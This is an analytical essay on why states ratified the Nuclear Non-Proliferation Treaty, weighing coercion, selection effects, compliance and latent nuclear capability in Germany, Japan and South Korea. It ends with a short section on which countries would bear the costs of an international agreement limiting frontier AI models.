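Verdier records a country as having a guarantee in any year when the United States or the Soviet Union had a formal duty to defend it. Japan therefore has the same value in 1972, when Nixon advised Sato to take his time, as in 1975, when Ingersoll asked for ratification as soon as possible. West Germany's value also stays the same throughout its long delay in ratifying.

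An ally may ratify sooner because protection makes a bomb less necessary, or because it fears losing that protection. The same pact can create both motives, so the 71 per cent could reflect only reassurance, only pressure or any mixture of the two. Verdier describes both, writing that NATO removed the need for national weapons programmes and that American defence arrangements in Asia and the Pacific gave Washington "unique leverage" over some allies.

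The figure could also partly reflect a selection effect, since governments that wanted good relations with a superpower may have been more willing both to ally with it and to join its treaty.

Researchers would need to know what the protector was doing each year to separate these explanations. If reassurance persuaded states to ratify, ratifications should follow new commitments or troop deployments, and if pressure did, they should follow warnings. Gerzhoy's theory would be harder to test even with such data, because in it the protector threatens and reassures at the same time.

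Verdier suggests that scholars can treat joining the treaty and forgoing a weapons programme as a single decision, which goes further than his evidence allows. He compares his results with studies of who seeks the bomb and finds that much the same factors predict both outcomes. But a state can join the treaty and still pursue weapons, and these are the cases that worry people most. South Korea and Taiwan both had American guarantees, joined the treaty and kept working on weapons.

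### Did members get more nuclear help?

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, studied more than 2,000 bilateral nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that treaty members got no more civilian nuclear help than other states, and perhaps less. His argument, which fits the agreements well, is that suppliers use nuclear help to strengthen their allies, to court the enemies of their enemies and, if they are democracies, to support other democracies.

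Fuhrmann's dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, also looks at deals that his theory did not predict. These deals suggested that newer suppliers might behave differently and that oil producers might get more help because of their oil. He tested both ideas and found little support for either.

Suppliers did not favor treaty members, which is a serious problem for the grand bargain as a description of how they behaved. Some of the most valuable deals, such as West Germany's 1975 sale to Brazil, went to states outside the treaty. A government that saw members getting no preference had less reason to join for the benefits promised in Article IV, as Moriyama concluded in Tokyo in 1974.

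The finding is weaker evidence against the claim that particular governments joined hoping to get or keep technology. After India's test, most major suppliers made their help depend on non-proliferation commitments. Indonesia, Egypt and Japan seem to have joined partly to get Western technology. A count of agreements can also miss what a government gained. Italy, for example, could ratify to protect its American fuel deliveries without signing a new agreement with the United States.

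### Threats that nobody had to carry out

Italy, Japan and South Korea all ratified the treaty, so suppliers never had to carry out their threats against them. O'Mahoney suggests this may be why Fuhrmann found no benefit from membership.

Suppose ten states buy fuel from the same suppliers. The suppliers would cut off six of them for refusing to ratify, but would keep supplying the other four regardless because they need good relations with them. The six ratify and the four stay out. All ten still receive fuel, so a comparison of members with non-members shows no difference in supply, even though six of them ratified because of the threat.

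The example depends on which states remain outside the treaty. If the suppliers had cut off the four holdouts, the data would show members doing better. The Carter administration exempted India from sanctions, which suggests that some holdouts were too useful to punish. But the argument does not easily explain why membership might make an agreement less likely, and O'Mahoney offers it only as a possibility.

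Researchers who study economic sanctions have the same difficulty. Nooruddin, in a general study of American sanctions submitted in 2001, calls it strategic censoring, because governments' choices determine which cases researchers can observe. He linked two equations, one for whether a government imposes sanctions and one for whether they succeed, and found that the unmeasured factors that lead to sanctions also make them less likely to succeed. A target's stubbornness could be one of these factors, since an easily frightened government gives way before the sanctions begin.

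Nicholas Miller applies this reasoning to nuclear weapons in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). Suppose twelve governments each value a weapons programme at 3. On the same scale, the harm from American sanctions would be 5 for eight of them, because they depend on American trade and protection, and only 1 for the other four. If all twelve believe the threat, the eight never start a programme, and the four start one and accept the sanctions. The record then contains four cases of sanctions, all of them failures, although the threat prevented the other eight programmes.

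The eight must also be spared punishment if they hold back, or they would gain nothing by doing so. Miller (2019) therefore urges governments to provide prompt and meaningful sanctions relief once they reach a deal.

Nicholas Miller of Brown University tests the argument on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and on a separate set of American sanctions cases. He dates the change to the late 1970s, when Congress wrote sanctions into law and the United States began to use them regularly. From then on, states that depended on the United States were less likely to pursue a bomb, but the sanctions it imposed mostly failed to stop programmes already under way. According to Miller, nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

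South Korea and Taiwan started programmes despite depending heavily on the United States, but both did so before the United States had made its threat believable. Miller's dissertation (2014) concludes from the Taiwanese and Pakistani cases that sanctions can stop an existing programme when a dependent government has underestimated the risk of being sanctioned. Visible successes should therefore be rare, because they require a government to have made that mistake.

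Miller's argument has an advantage over Verdier's variable for guarantees because it helps distinguish reassurance from threat. If protection had restrained allies only by reassuring them, its effect should have been much the same before and after the late 1970s. A stronger effect after Congress acted points towards the threat. But Miller also thinks that dependent states are more receptive to norms the United States promotes, so persuasion may explain some of the effect.

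The main suppliers were also restricting their exports in the mid-1970s, as Julia Macdonald points out in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Miller's later book. She finds his emphasis on sanctions convincing but thinks it is difficult to separate their effect from that of the export controls. The count includes only about a dozen programmes, too few for a statistical analysis to help much in separating the two.

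Invisible successes are also easy to overclaim. The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014) quotes Miller saying that American efforts were important in stopping Japan, Taiwan and Australia from following China after its 1964 test. The Taiwanese records support him, but the Australian case is much weaker because Nixon declined to press Gorton.

Miller's results are about starting weapons programmes, so they support O'Mahoney's point about ratification only by analogy. Testing it directly would require collecting the threats that suppliers made over the treaty, including those they never carried out, but most were made in confidential telegrams and conversations. Even a complete collection would miss people who worried about losing their fuel before any supplier had threatened them, as some Japanese supporters of ratification did in 1974.

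## Whether the treaty restrains its members or only selects them

Few members of the treaty have tried to build a bomb. Kaplow's *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* counts 16 states, apart from the five recognised nuclear powers, that had an active weapons programme between 1968 and the early 2010s. Nine of them belonged to the treaty at some point during the programme. By contrast, the few states that never joined include India, Pakistan and Israel. But governments chose whether to join, some of them under pressure, so members may have differed from non-members before the treaty could affect either.

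In a hypothetical world of 100 states, 80 have no interest in a bomb. The other 20 are interested, and 10 of them would start a programme if nothing stopped them.

| What happens | Members seeking a bomb | Non-members seeking one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the uninterested join, and the treaty changes nothing | 0 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 10 |
| Suppliers press 16 interested states to join, and the treaty changes nothing | 8 of 96 | 2 of 4 | 10 |
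| Suppliers press the same 16 to join, and the treaty stops three in four programmes among members | 2 of 96 | 2 of 4 | 4 |

Members' records look much better than non-members' in every row, but the treaty prevents programmes only in the last. Pressure to join brings in states that wanted to keep the option of building a bomb, so if the treaty does nothing to restrain them, the members' record should get worse. If few members seek a bomb, that is therefore better evidence of restraint when many joined under pressure than when they volunteered.

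It still doesn't prove that the treaty restrained its members. Whoever pressed a state to join may keep pressing it afterwards, as the United States did with South Korea and Taiwan. Suppliers can also press only the states that depend on them. Suppose the treaty has no effect, and the four states that resist in the second row are the most determined and all start programmes. The other six seekers are then among the 16 pressed members. Even a researcher who could identify the interested states would find 6 of 16 members seeking a bomb, compared with all 4 non-members.

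### Easy promises and careful joiners

The same difficulty affects research on treaties in general. By the 1990s a group of scholars had found that states mostly keep their agreements with little enforcement, and had concluded that most violations come from vague wording or limited capacity. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply that compliance may be high because the treaties require little. They compare the scholars' reasoning to that of a school board member who has cut orchestra rehearsals and finds that her orchestras make no more mistakes at concerts than those in a district that kept them. Without checking whether her orchestras have switched to easier music, she concludes that rehearsals are useless.

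Governments also choose what to promise, and they seldom spend years negotiating rules they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore measure a treaty's depth by how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. In their model of two countries with 100 per cent tariffs, threatening two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent. Larger cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the treaty's benefit, and even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

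Mexico and South Korea accepted the same text, but the NPT was shallow for Mexico, which gave up little by joining, and deep for South Korea, which gave up more. The treaty's good overall record could come mainly from members like Mexico. The argument about depth fits the history of the members that gave up more quite well, since South Korea and Taiwan stopped their weapons programmes only after repeated American threats.

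*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) tests for selection in a different treaty. Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Beth Simmons had found in 2000 that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions. But von Stein shows that future signatories changed their behaviour before they signed. Starting about four years beforehand, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent.

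Von Stein's statistical model lets causes that nobody can measure, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy, affect both signing and later behaviour. With this correction, signing made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a country had lifted them, and had almost no effect after that. She estimates that selection accounts for 31 to 95 per cent of the effect that the ordinary method finds. She concludes that Article VIII mostly screened out governments that did not mean to comply, because signing took enough effort and political capital to deter them.

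Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They accept that treaties screen their members but deny that this is evidence against restraint. A government that intends to comply when it signs may later be tempted to stop, and having signed gives it a reason to resist. The treaty can also improve a government's behaviour before it signs, if it is preparing to join.

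They also argue that von Stein's method produces unreliable estimates. When they ran her model without the correction for selection, the effect for countries with very recent restrictions rose only from about 10 to 14 percentage points. Most of the gap between her results and the earlier ones therefore came from other choices, such as how each model handled the passage of time. They then paired each signatory, where they could, with a similar country that did not sign but had restricted payments just as often over the previous four years. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to have restrictions, with a plausible range of 4 to 43.

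Simmons and Hopkins make the stronger logical argument, and their test is easier to check. But pairing countries cannot remove unmeasured differences between them. Simmons and Hopkins use membership of the world trade agreement and openness to foreign capital as signs of political will, which reduces this problem but does not resolve it.

The NPT probably screened its members less than the IMF's Article VIII did. The IMF usually urged a country to sign only after it had removed most of its restrictions, whereas a government could ratify the NPT while running a weapons programme and admit inspectors later. From 1974, the United States and Canada were also trying to bring in states whose intentions they doubted. South Africa is an exception because it dismantled its bombs before joining. This could equally be screening or the early compliance that Simmons and Hopkins describe.

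### Fuhrmann and Lupu's comparison

*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes three types of member. Some never wanted a bomb. Others did, but joined because of pressure from allies, the prospect of getting nuclear technology or fear of becoming outcasts. The rest joined willingly under one government, but a later government regretted it. Nobody can reliably sort members into these groups, because a government that wants a bomb has every reason to pretend it doesn't.

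In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu try to separate the treaty's effect from states' existing interest in nuclear weapons. They list 13 earlier statistical studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship. For their own analysis, they first estimate how likely each state was to ratify in each year, then use that estimate, together with other variables, as a proxy for how much the state wanted nuclear weapons.

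They then pair one country in one year that had joined the treaty with another that had not but that the model rates as very similar. They drop non-members with no close match, so countries as different as Fiji and Pakistan are not compared. Within the matched group, a non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for a member. If these are chances of starting a programme, and they stay constant, about half of the non-members would start one within ten years, compared with 11 per cent of the members.

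That is a very large effect, and Fuhrmann and Lupu calculate that an unmeasured cause would have to be quite strong to reverse the finding. CSIS calls theirs the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question. Weapons programmes are rare, and researchers disagree about when the secret ones began and ended, so recoding a few cases can change a result.

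Pressure could bias the comparison in either direction. If the states that outsiders pressured into joining were more interested in a bomb than the model shows, the treaty did more than the estimate implies. But dependence on the United States made governments more likely to ratify and, on Nicholas Miller's evidence, less likely to start a weapons programme. Unless the matching fully captures that dependence, the estimate of the treaty's effect includes the effect of American leverage. Members also have more reason than non-members to hide a programme, because for them it is a violation, and undiscovered programmes would make the treaty look more effective than it was.

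A study described by the Rising Powers Initiative, a research project, is less encouraging. It treats starting a nuclear weapons programme, getting a bomb and giving up the programme as separate steps. It finds that the non-proliferation regime discourages new programmes but makes states that already have one less likely to abandon it. Selection may explain the second finding too. If the treaty and the threats around it deter less committed governments, those that go ahead anyway will be unusually determined.

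### Watching what other members do

Kaplow, who defines compliance as not seeking nuclear weapons, argues that many members will comply only while enough others do. Each government has its own threshold. One that faces no threat and has no nuclear industry will comply however many others cheat, while a capable government with dangerous neighbours may need almost everyone to comply. Nobody can see directly how many members are cheating, so governments judge by the treaty's record.

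Kaplow expects a clean record to matter more when verification is strong, because governments then learn more from it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its neighbour is cheating, and will comply only if it believes the chance is below 10 per cent. If inspectors would catch four cheats in five and they find nothing, the chance falls to about 5 per cent and the government complies. If they would catch only one cheat in ten, the same clean report leaves the chance at about 18 per cent and the government does not comply.

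Kaplow contrasts the 1970s, when few governments could be sure that the treaty would last, with the 1990s. In the 1970s, members including South Korea, Taiwan, Iraq, Iran and Libya were developing the means to make weapons, and Japanese officials warned the Americans that further tests by India or others might lead Japan to seek its own bomb. In the 1990s, South Africa disarmed, Argentina and Brazil ended their nuclear weapons efforts, 51 countries joined the treaty, and no country started a new weapons programme. Kaplow also reports strong statistical support for his theory, and he makes the same case in *Compliance*, a chapter of his later book (Kaplow 2022).

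The 1990s fit this account less neatly than they first appear to. During that decade it also emerged that Iraq, a member under inspection, had been running a large secret programme, and North Korea gave its first notice of withdrawal. Both events should have alarmed governments if they were responding only to the treaty's record. The end of the Cold War is another plausible reason for the lull. In the 1970s, Park Chung Hee was worried about American troops leaving, and the treaty's prospects hardly appear in what is known of his motives.

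Kaplow allows that some members' behaviour may count for more than others', and this version of his theory is more convincing. Erlander in Sweden cared about West Germany rather than the average member, and Japan learns almost nothing from Fiji's perfect compliance.

### Inspectors, a legal line and the nuclear industry

Membership could hold back a reluctant government in three ways. Inspections are the most direct, because they raise the chance that others will discover a programme in time to stop it. Bressler (2021) writes in CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea is a borderline case, since it may have built a weapon before it left the treaty, but it had never accepted full inspections. Iraq's weapons programme got far without being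 caught, but did not produce a weapon.

Detecting a violation is useful only if someone acts on it. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* points out that neither the treaty nor the IAEA is designed or empowered to enforce the rules. The treaty does make it easier for other governments to agree to punish a member with a secret bomb programme, because the programme is a clear breach. The same programme in a non-member would be alarming but would break no promise under the treaty. American officials seem to have valued this distinction, since in 1978 they sought Taiwan's assurance that it was still bound by the NPT.

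But Washington wanted to stop the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear work well before it became a clear violation of the treaty, so it had to rely on its own leverage.

The third way is through domestic politics. A power company that runs on imported fuel, along with its banks and customers, will lose a great deal if its government breaks the treaty. Japan's nuclear industry helped Miki win ratification for this reason, and afterwards it had even more plants to protect. But *International Institutions Mobilize* (2013), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, draws on Stephen Chaudoin's research to point out that those who lose from compliance can organise too. Some of Taiwan's nuclear scientists were such a group. In North Korea, the promised Soviet reactors were never built, so no industry grew up around them that could argue for compliance.

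### Can a coerced signature gain force?

These constraints apply whether or not a government joined willingly. Inspectors have the same rights in a country that ratified under threat, and a later leader who wants a bomb has to expel or deceive them. Fred Iklé also expected ratification to make it harder domestically for later governments to choose the bomb.

Simmons and Hopkins argue that ratifying a treaty commits a government partly because it must first win support for restricting itself. Miki had to persuade his party and the nuclear industry, whereas Park needed only the approval of an assembly he controlled. This difference may explain why Park's signature bound him so little.

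Japan's later conduct offers some support. A Japanese defence policy review in 1994–95 concluded that nuclear weapons would not serve the country's strategy, and Kaplow notes that the review listed the possible breakdown of the non-proliferation regime among the costs of acquiring them. Worries about fuel had helped bring Japan into the treaty two decades earlier. Its planners now treated the treaty's survival as a Japanese interest, though they could also count on American protection.

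Von Stein argues that Article VIII has little power once the conditions that led a state to sign have changed. Her findings suggest a harder test for a state that joined under pressure, which is whether the treaty still restrains it after the pressure ends. Taiwan did badly on this test, because some Taiwanese felt less bound by their promise once Washington had recognised Beijing. Italy did better. It closed its last nuclear power plants in 1990, after a referendum, and so no longer needed the uranium that had helped to make it ratify, but it has stayed in the treaty and has not sought a bomb. The suppliers' threat over fuel can no longer explain Italy's restraint, though American protection and public opinion may be enough to explain it.

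## What reluctant members kept: latent nuclear capability

Italy, which joined under pressure over fuel, has since closed its nuclear power plants. Japan, which joined a year later, now has nearly ten tonnes of separated plutonium on its own soil. South Korea has no separated plutonium and is asking the United States to let it enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. The treaty allows enrichment and reprocessing under inspection, so none of this breaks it.

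### Hedging and ordinary nuclear industry

A state hedges when it has no nuclear weapons but deliberately keeps the latent capability to build them later. Two countries can own identical plants while only one is hedging, so the plants alone don't establish intent. The best evidence is what leaders say in private. A plant that makes no commercial sense is weaker evidence, because governments also waste money on nuclear projects out of pride or bad forecasting.

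In *Never Say Never Again*, the political scientist Ariel Levite asks why the dozens of nuclear-armed states predicted in the 1960s never appeared. He gives the United States most of the credit, for creating a political climate that encouraged restraint. But he also argues that many governments stopped partway to a bomb. The Rising Powers Initiative's summary of the article defines this hedging as a national strategy between pursuing a bomb and giving one up. If Levite is right, the number of states without nuclear weapons is a poor guide to how many gave up the means to build them.

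Hedging is an easy label to overuse, since almost any nuclear industry can seem to fit it. Levite himself warned in a 2019 chapter, excerpted by the Carnegie Endowment, that researchers need good primary evidence and must consider other explanations. Volpe (2015), in *Proliferation Persuasion*, lists four reasons why a government might have the plants and not build a bomb. It may fear the penalties, want a larger capacity before it risks them, want only the energy, or never have decided what the plants were for. A government that only wants energy isn't hedging, even if it could quickly turn to building a bomb.

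### How the permitted plants shorten the path

Article IV calls peaceful nuclear energy an "inalienable right" and does not mention enrichment or reprocessing. According to *Atomic Inducements* (Volpe 2017), the United States has tried to restrict both through its own nuclear cooperation agreements, known as 123 agreements. The United Arab Emirates and Taiwan agreed to forgo both technologies, but Vietnam, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and South Korea would not.

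These plants matter because making the nuclear material is usually the hardest part of making a bomb. Engineers measure enrichment in units of separative work. Producing one kilogram of 90 per cent enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 units, if the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235. About 143 of those units are needed to reach 4 per cent, the level of ordinary reactor fuel. A country with a stock of that fuel has already done about three-quarters of the enrichment work.

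The shortcut is even greater with plutonium, because reprocessing separates the weapon material itself. Inspections make it likely that other governments will notice if a state takes either path, but they don't make the path longer, so detection helps only if there is enough time left to respond.

### Germany: a bargaining chip that lost its value

The best evidence of West German intent is a private remark Franz Josef Strauss made to the physicist Otto Haxel in the early 1960s. According to Kühn in *Germany and Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century*, Strauss said he was not so stupid as to think Germany could afford its own nuclear weapons, but he wanted the capability as a bargaining chip. American intelligence estimated in 1966 that West Germany could have a device ready to test in about a year if it ignored safeguards and other political restrictions.

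Willy Brandt condemned "nuclear blackmail" in 1968, but he too made joining the treaty conditional on freedom for West Germany's civilian nuclear industry. A year after signing, West Germany set up Urenco with Britain and the Netherlands to enrich uranium in centrifuges. In 1971 it opened a reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe.

Kühn finds that the government wanted reprocessing because it expected to need plutonium for a new generation of reactors and had nowhere to put its nuclear waste. Electricity companies were so reluctant to reprocess that the government threatened to withhold licences for new power stations unless they planned a large reprocessing plant. A state that only wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons might have done the same, but the government did have a waste problem to solve.

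West Germany cancelled the large plant in 1989 after years of protests and rising costs, and the Karlsruhe plant closed in 1990. The last plutonium stored at Hanau went to France in 2005. Kühn argues that a democratic government gives up latency once it is no longer necessary for security, credible as a threat or acceptable to voters, and that by the 1990s Germany's latency was none of these. Wolfgang Ischinger, a former chairman of the Munich Security Conference, told Kühn that security played no part in the 2011 decision to phase out nuclear power.

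This explains the end of the plutonium route, but it explains less well why uranium enrichment continues. Urenco still enriches at Gronau, in north-western Germany, and Harald Müller, another contributor to Kühn's book, says that Germany's centrifuge expertise justified its place in the nuclear talks with Iran. But Urenco is partly British- and Dutch-owned, so Germany could not use the plant for weapons without breaking with two allies as well as with the IAEA.

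The German debate of 2026 is mostly about whose nuclear weapons would protect the country. In February Chancellor Friedrich Merz announced talks with President Emmanuel Macron of France on European nuclear deterrence within NATO. Some Germans want the country to have its own weapons, including, according to Payne, members of the far-right Alternative for Germany and Frank Pieper, a serving brigadier general. One survey found the public evenly divided on this, while others found a majority against.

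Payne doubts that Germany will leave the treaty under present conditions. German commentators, much like Adenauer in 1956, doubt that Washington is still willing to use its forces to defend Europe, but Payne notes that they seldom question whether those forces are strong enough.

### Japan's plutonium

Japan's Cabinet Office's *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026) gives the latest official figures, for the end of 2025.

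| Where Japan's separated plutonium is | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Japan | 9.9 |
| Britain | 21.7 |
| France | 12.8 |
| Total | 44.4 |

American officials told South Korea in 1975 that 20 kilograms of plutonium was enough for about three bombs. At that rate, the plutonium in Japan would be enough for nearly 1,500. 1news.az's *Beijing sounds the alarm over Tokyo's nuclear potential* reports a similar calculation by Dai Huaicheng of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, who estimates that the whole 44.4 tonnes would be enough for several thousand warheads.

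Dai's figure exaggerates what Japan could do quickly. More than three-quarters of its plutonium is in Europe. Only about two-thirds of the domestic stock consists of isotopes that readily sustain a chain reaction, compared with more than 90 per cent in weapons-grade plutonium, so it would be harder to use in a reliable bomb. Over a quarter of the domestic stock is already inside finished reactor fuel. Still, a tenth of the rest of that stock would be a lot of plutonium for a first arsenal.

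The size of Japan's plutonium stock is poor evidence of hedging, because the setbacks in its civilian programme can explain it. Japan paid British and French companies to reprocess its spent fuel, expecting to use the plutonium in its own reactors. It promised in 2018 to reduce the stock, but its reactors used none in 2025, and the 1.3 tonnes that arrived from France as fuel did not change the total. In Japan, the large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho is still unfinished after repeated delays, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026). An older one at Tokai is being dismantled, though Japan also has an enrichment plant, as the Japanese Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Inventory and Inventory changes of Nuclear Material in Japan* shows. Most of Japan's plutonium is also still in Europe, and a government that wanted a quick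 route to a bomb would be unlikely to leave it there.

In June 2026 the IAEA again concluded that all nuclear material in Japan had remained in peaceful use. Inspectors can verify how Japan has used the material, but not why its government wants to keep it.

Japanese politicians have become more willing to discuss nuclear weapons. Kommersant's *Япония позволила себе табуированную лексику* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, said it was time to lift the unspoken ban on asking whether Japan should keep its three non-nuclear principles. One of those principles forbids letting nuclear weapons into the country. Dropping that one alone would allow the United States to station nuclear weapons in Japan, as it does in Germany, without Japan building its own.

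### What Washington has promised Seoul

South Korea has a large reactor industry but no enrichment or reprocessing plant. Under its 123 agreement it needs American consent for either activity, whereas Japan has had advance consent to reprocess since 1988.

President Lee Jae Myung met President Donald Trump in October 2025, and in November the two governments issued a joint fact sheet. In it, the United States approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines and promised to support a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing. The Korean column *난항 겪는 '한·미 원자력 협상'...신뢰 회복이 관건* (유, 2026) describes this as an agreement to widen South Korea's rights. Those rights have not widened so far, because the consent rule still applies.

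Formal negotiations opened in Seoul in June 2026 (Park, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*, 2026). The governments planned a second round for July but still had no date on 1 October (The Korea Times, *Korea expects faster progress in security talks with US following investment announcement*, 2026). On 29 October an American official told reporters that he saw room for cooperation on both technologies but that "there are a lot of issues" to work through (Korea JoongAng Daily, *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*). According to The Korea Times' *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action* (2026), a report the next day quoted a senior South Korean official as saying that the talks were on hold.

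The submarines could also leave South Korea holding enriched uranium under looser inspection, even if it never gets an enrichment plant. In September it told the IAEA that it wanted to discuss an arrangement under Article 14 of its safeguards agreement, which lets a state take nuclear material out of ordinary inspection for a military use other than explosives, such as powering a submarine.

In July 2026 the United States signed a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that would permit enrichment there, though Trump said a day later that it depended on Saudi recognition of Israel. The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) asks why Washington should be stricter with South Korea, an established ally. The complaint is fair about civilian fuel, but South Korea borders North Korea and once had a secret weapons programme, so American officials have reasons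 for caution unrelated to its skill at running reactors.

### Volpe's bargaining theory

Volpe's dissertation argues that governments often stop just short of building a bomb because being that close lets them bargain. Another government will make concessions to prevent a bomb only if it believes that the bomb will be built if it refuses and won't be built if it agrees. More advanced nuclear technology makes the threat to build a bomb easier to believe, but makes the promise not to build one harder to believe.

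In this invented example, a bomb would do the other government harm worth 10.

| What the state has | Chance of a bomb without a deal | Chance with a deal | Most the other government would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | 10% | 5% | 0.5 |
| A first enrichment or reprocessing plant | 50% | 10% | 4 |
| A large plant and a stockpile | 80% | 60% | 2 |

The state's bargaining position is strongest in the middle row, which Volpe calls the "sweet spot". Beyond that point, the state must accept more intrusive limits before anyone will trust its promise, and its own programme becomes harder to stop.

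He says Italy played up the prospect of getting nuclear weapons in the 1960s to obtain more military help, and Japan did the same to get Okinawa back. By 1975 the CIA had noticed the pattern and expected it to become more common. Strauss's remark to Haxel also fits this pattern. Japan fits the theory somewhat less well, because the Tokai plant started only in 1977, five years after Okinawa's return. Japan was bargaining with what it might build, so the sweet spot may come before the first plant.

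Volpe advises offering countries political, economic and military help to give up sensitive programmes early, before they have built anything expensive. He thinks denial and coercion are getting harder, because buyers can turn to France, Russia and eventually China, and because sanctions on allies also hurt the United States. He expected such offers to hold promise for Saudi Arabia and Jordan but not for countries with mature nuclear industries, such as Japan and South Korea.

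The advice is sensible but harder to follow than it looks. In the example, Washington should offer no more than 0.5 for an early deal, but a government that knows it could get 4 after building one plant will hold out for more. Volpe also acknowledges the moral hazard that rewarding restraint encourages other countries to look unrestrained. And at the research stage, Washington can't easily tell which countries would ever build a plant, so it would reward some that never would have.

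Washington has since agreed to let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium, the outcome that the US buyouts Volpe imagined were supposed to prevent. South Korea is offering the United States inducements to get latent capability. It is investing there as part of a 350-billion-dollar commitment made in exchange for lower tariffs. A South Korean vice minister told lawmakers that investment was "closely linked to security matters", and his ministry hoped that new projects would speed up the nuclear talks.

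### Did coerced members hedge more?

Reluctant members would have had reason to keep the ability to build a bomb. A government that joined to keep its fuel supply may not have changed its mind about the bomb, and keeping the means to build one is a legal way to limit what it gave up. Members that had nuclear industries and joined without much pressure provide a comparison.

| Member | Outside pressure to ratify | Enrichment and reprocessing now |
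|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Little | Enriches through Urenco |
| Sweden | Little | Neither |
| Germany | Disputed | Enriches through Urenco; gave up reprocessing |
| Japan | Some, mostly late | Enrichment plant; unfinished reprocessing plant |
| Italy | Strong | Neither |
| South Korea | Strong | Neither |
| Taiwan | Little before ratifying, heavy afterwards | Neither |

The claim that reluctant members hedged fails if hedging means having enrichment or reprocessing plants. The two states that suppliers pressed hardest to ratify have neither, and the Netherlands, which joined willingly, has the same centrifuges as Germany, a reluctant member. A government too weak to resist pressure to join the treaty was probably also too weak to resist pressure to forgo the plants. Washington, for example, stopped South Korea from buying a French reprocessing plant within a year of South Korea's ratification.

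The claim does better at explaining what governments want. South Korea has sought these technologies for half a century, while Sweden has not. But South Korea, unlike Sweden, has a nuclear-armed neighbour that denies its right to exist, and such a threat would make a country both harder to bring into the treaty and keener to keep a weapons option. Seven cases are too few to separate the effect of reluctance to join from that of the threat. West Germany and the Netherlands are the closest match, since they shared an alliance, an enemy and a technology. They ended up with much the same plants, and only Strauss's remark and others like it suggest that the West German ones ever also served to keep a weapons option open.

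### Incomplete renunciation, or its price?

One view is that latency shows the renunciation was never complete. West Germany and Japan promised not to acquire nuclear weapons but kept much of what they would need to make them. If American protection failed, either could reconsider from a much stronger starting point than Sweden or Italy. On this view, the treaty's success depends on alliances outside it, and the debates in Berlin and Tokyo are to be expected when those alliances look unreliable.

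The other view is that letting states keep a latent capability was the concession that made their renunciation of nuclear weapons last. Brandt could sign because West Germany's nuclear industry would survive. In the 1974 ratification debate, his party's parliamentary spokesperson said the party would consent because the treaty left open the option of a European nuclear force. Neither Brandt nor Miki could easily have won over industry and conservatives at home if the treaty had closed their countries' enrichment and reprocessing plants.

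Germany is the best evidence for this second view. It kept the plutonium route for two decades after signing, then abandoned it over cost and public opposition, without any foreign government demanding it. A state determined to keep the option of building a bomb would have resisted more. The concession was not always necessary, however. South Korea and Taiwan have stayed non-nuclear without it, though the United States repeatedly had to enforce their restraint and South Korea still resents the unequal terms.

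The second view is probably right about Japan in 1976, but it is less reassuring about Japan today. The nuclear industry that helped Miki ratify the treaty still has reasons to defend it, since the industry depends on foreign uranium. But if a future government stopped listening to the industry, it would still have the plutonium and could build a weapon much faster than Park Chung Hee could have.

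## Which of these levers an AI agreement could use

Latent capability would be a problem for an AI agreement from the first day, because the chips that serve a country's banks and hospitals can also help train an advanced AI model. Researchers have proposed several treaties that would bar members from training models above a certain level of capability and let inspectors into their largest data centres, but none has been adopted. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, describes one in which a state would have to restrict its trade in AI products with uncertified states to be certified itself, which goes further than the NPT's rules on trade with non-members.

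### Who would give up most

Few countries could build frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. At the start of 2025 these were mainly the United States and China, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report by Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Dennis and colleagues thought France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates might join them. The sorting below builds on the report's list, but the costs are rough judgements.

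| States | What a limit on frontier models would take from them | Likely compliance cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fiji, Lesotho | An option they could not use | Very low |
| Malaysia, Singapore | Some data-centre business | Low |
| Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | Some sales of chips or chipmaking equipment | Moderate |
| France, Canada, the United Arab Emirates | The chance to build frontier models of their own | High |
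| Russia, Iran, North Korea | Possible military uses against stronger enemies | Probably high, but hard to judge |
| United States, China | The lead, or the chance of taking it | Highest |

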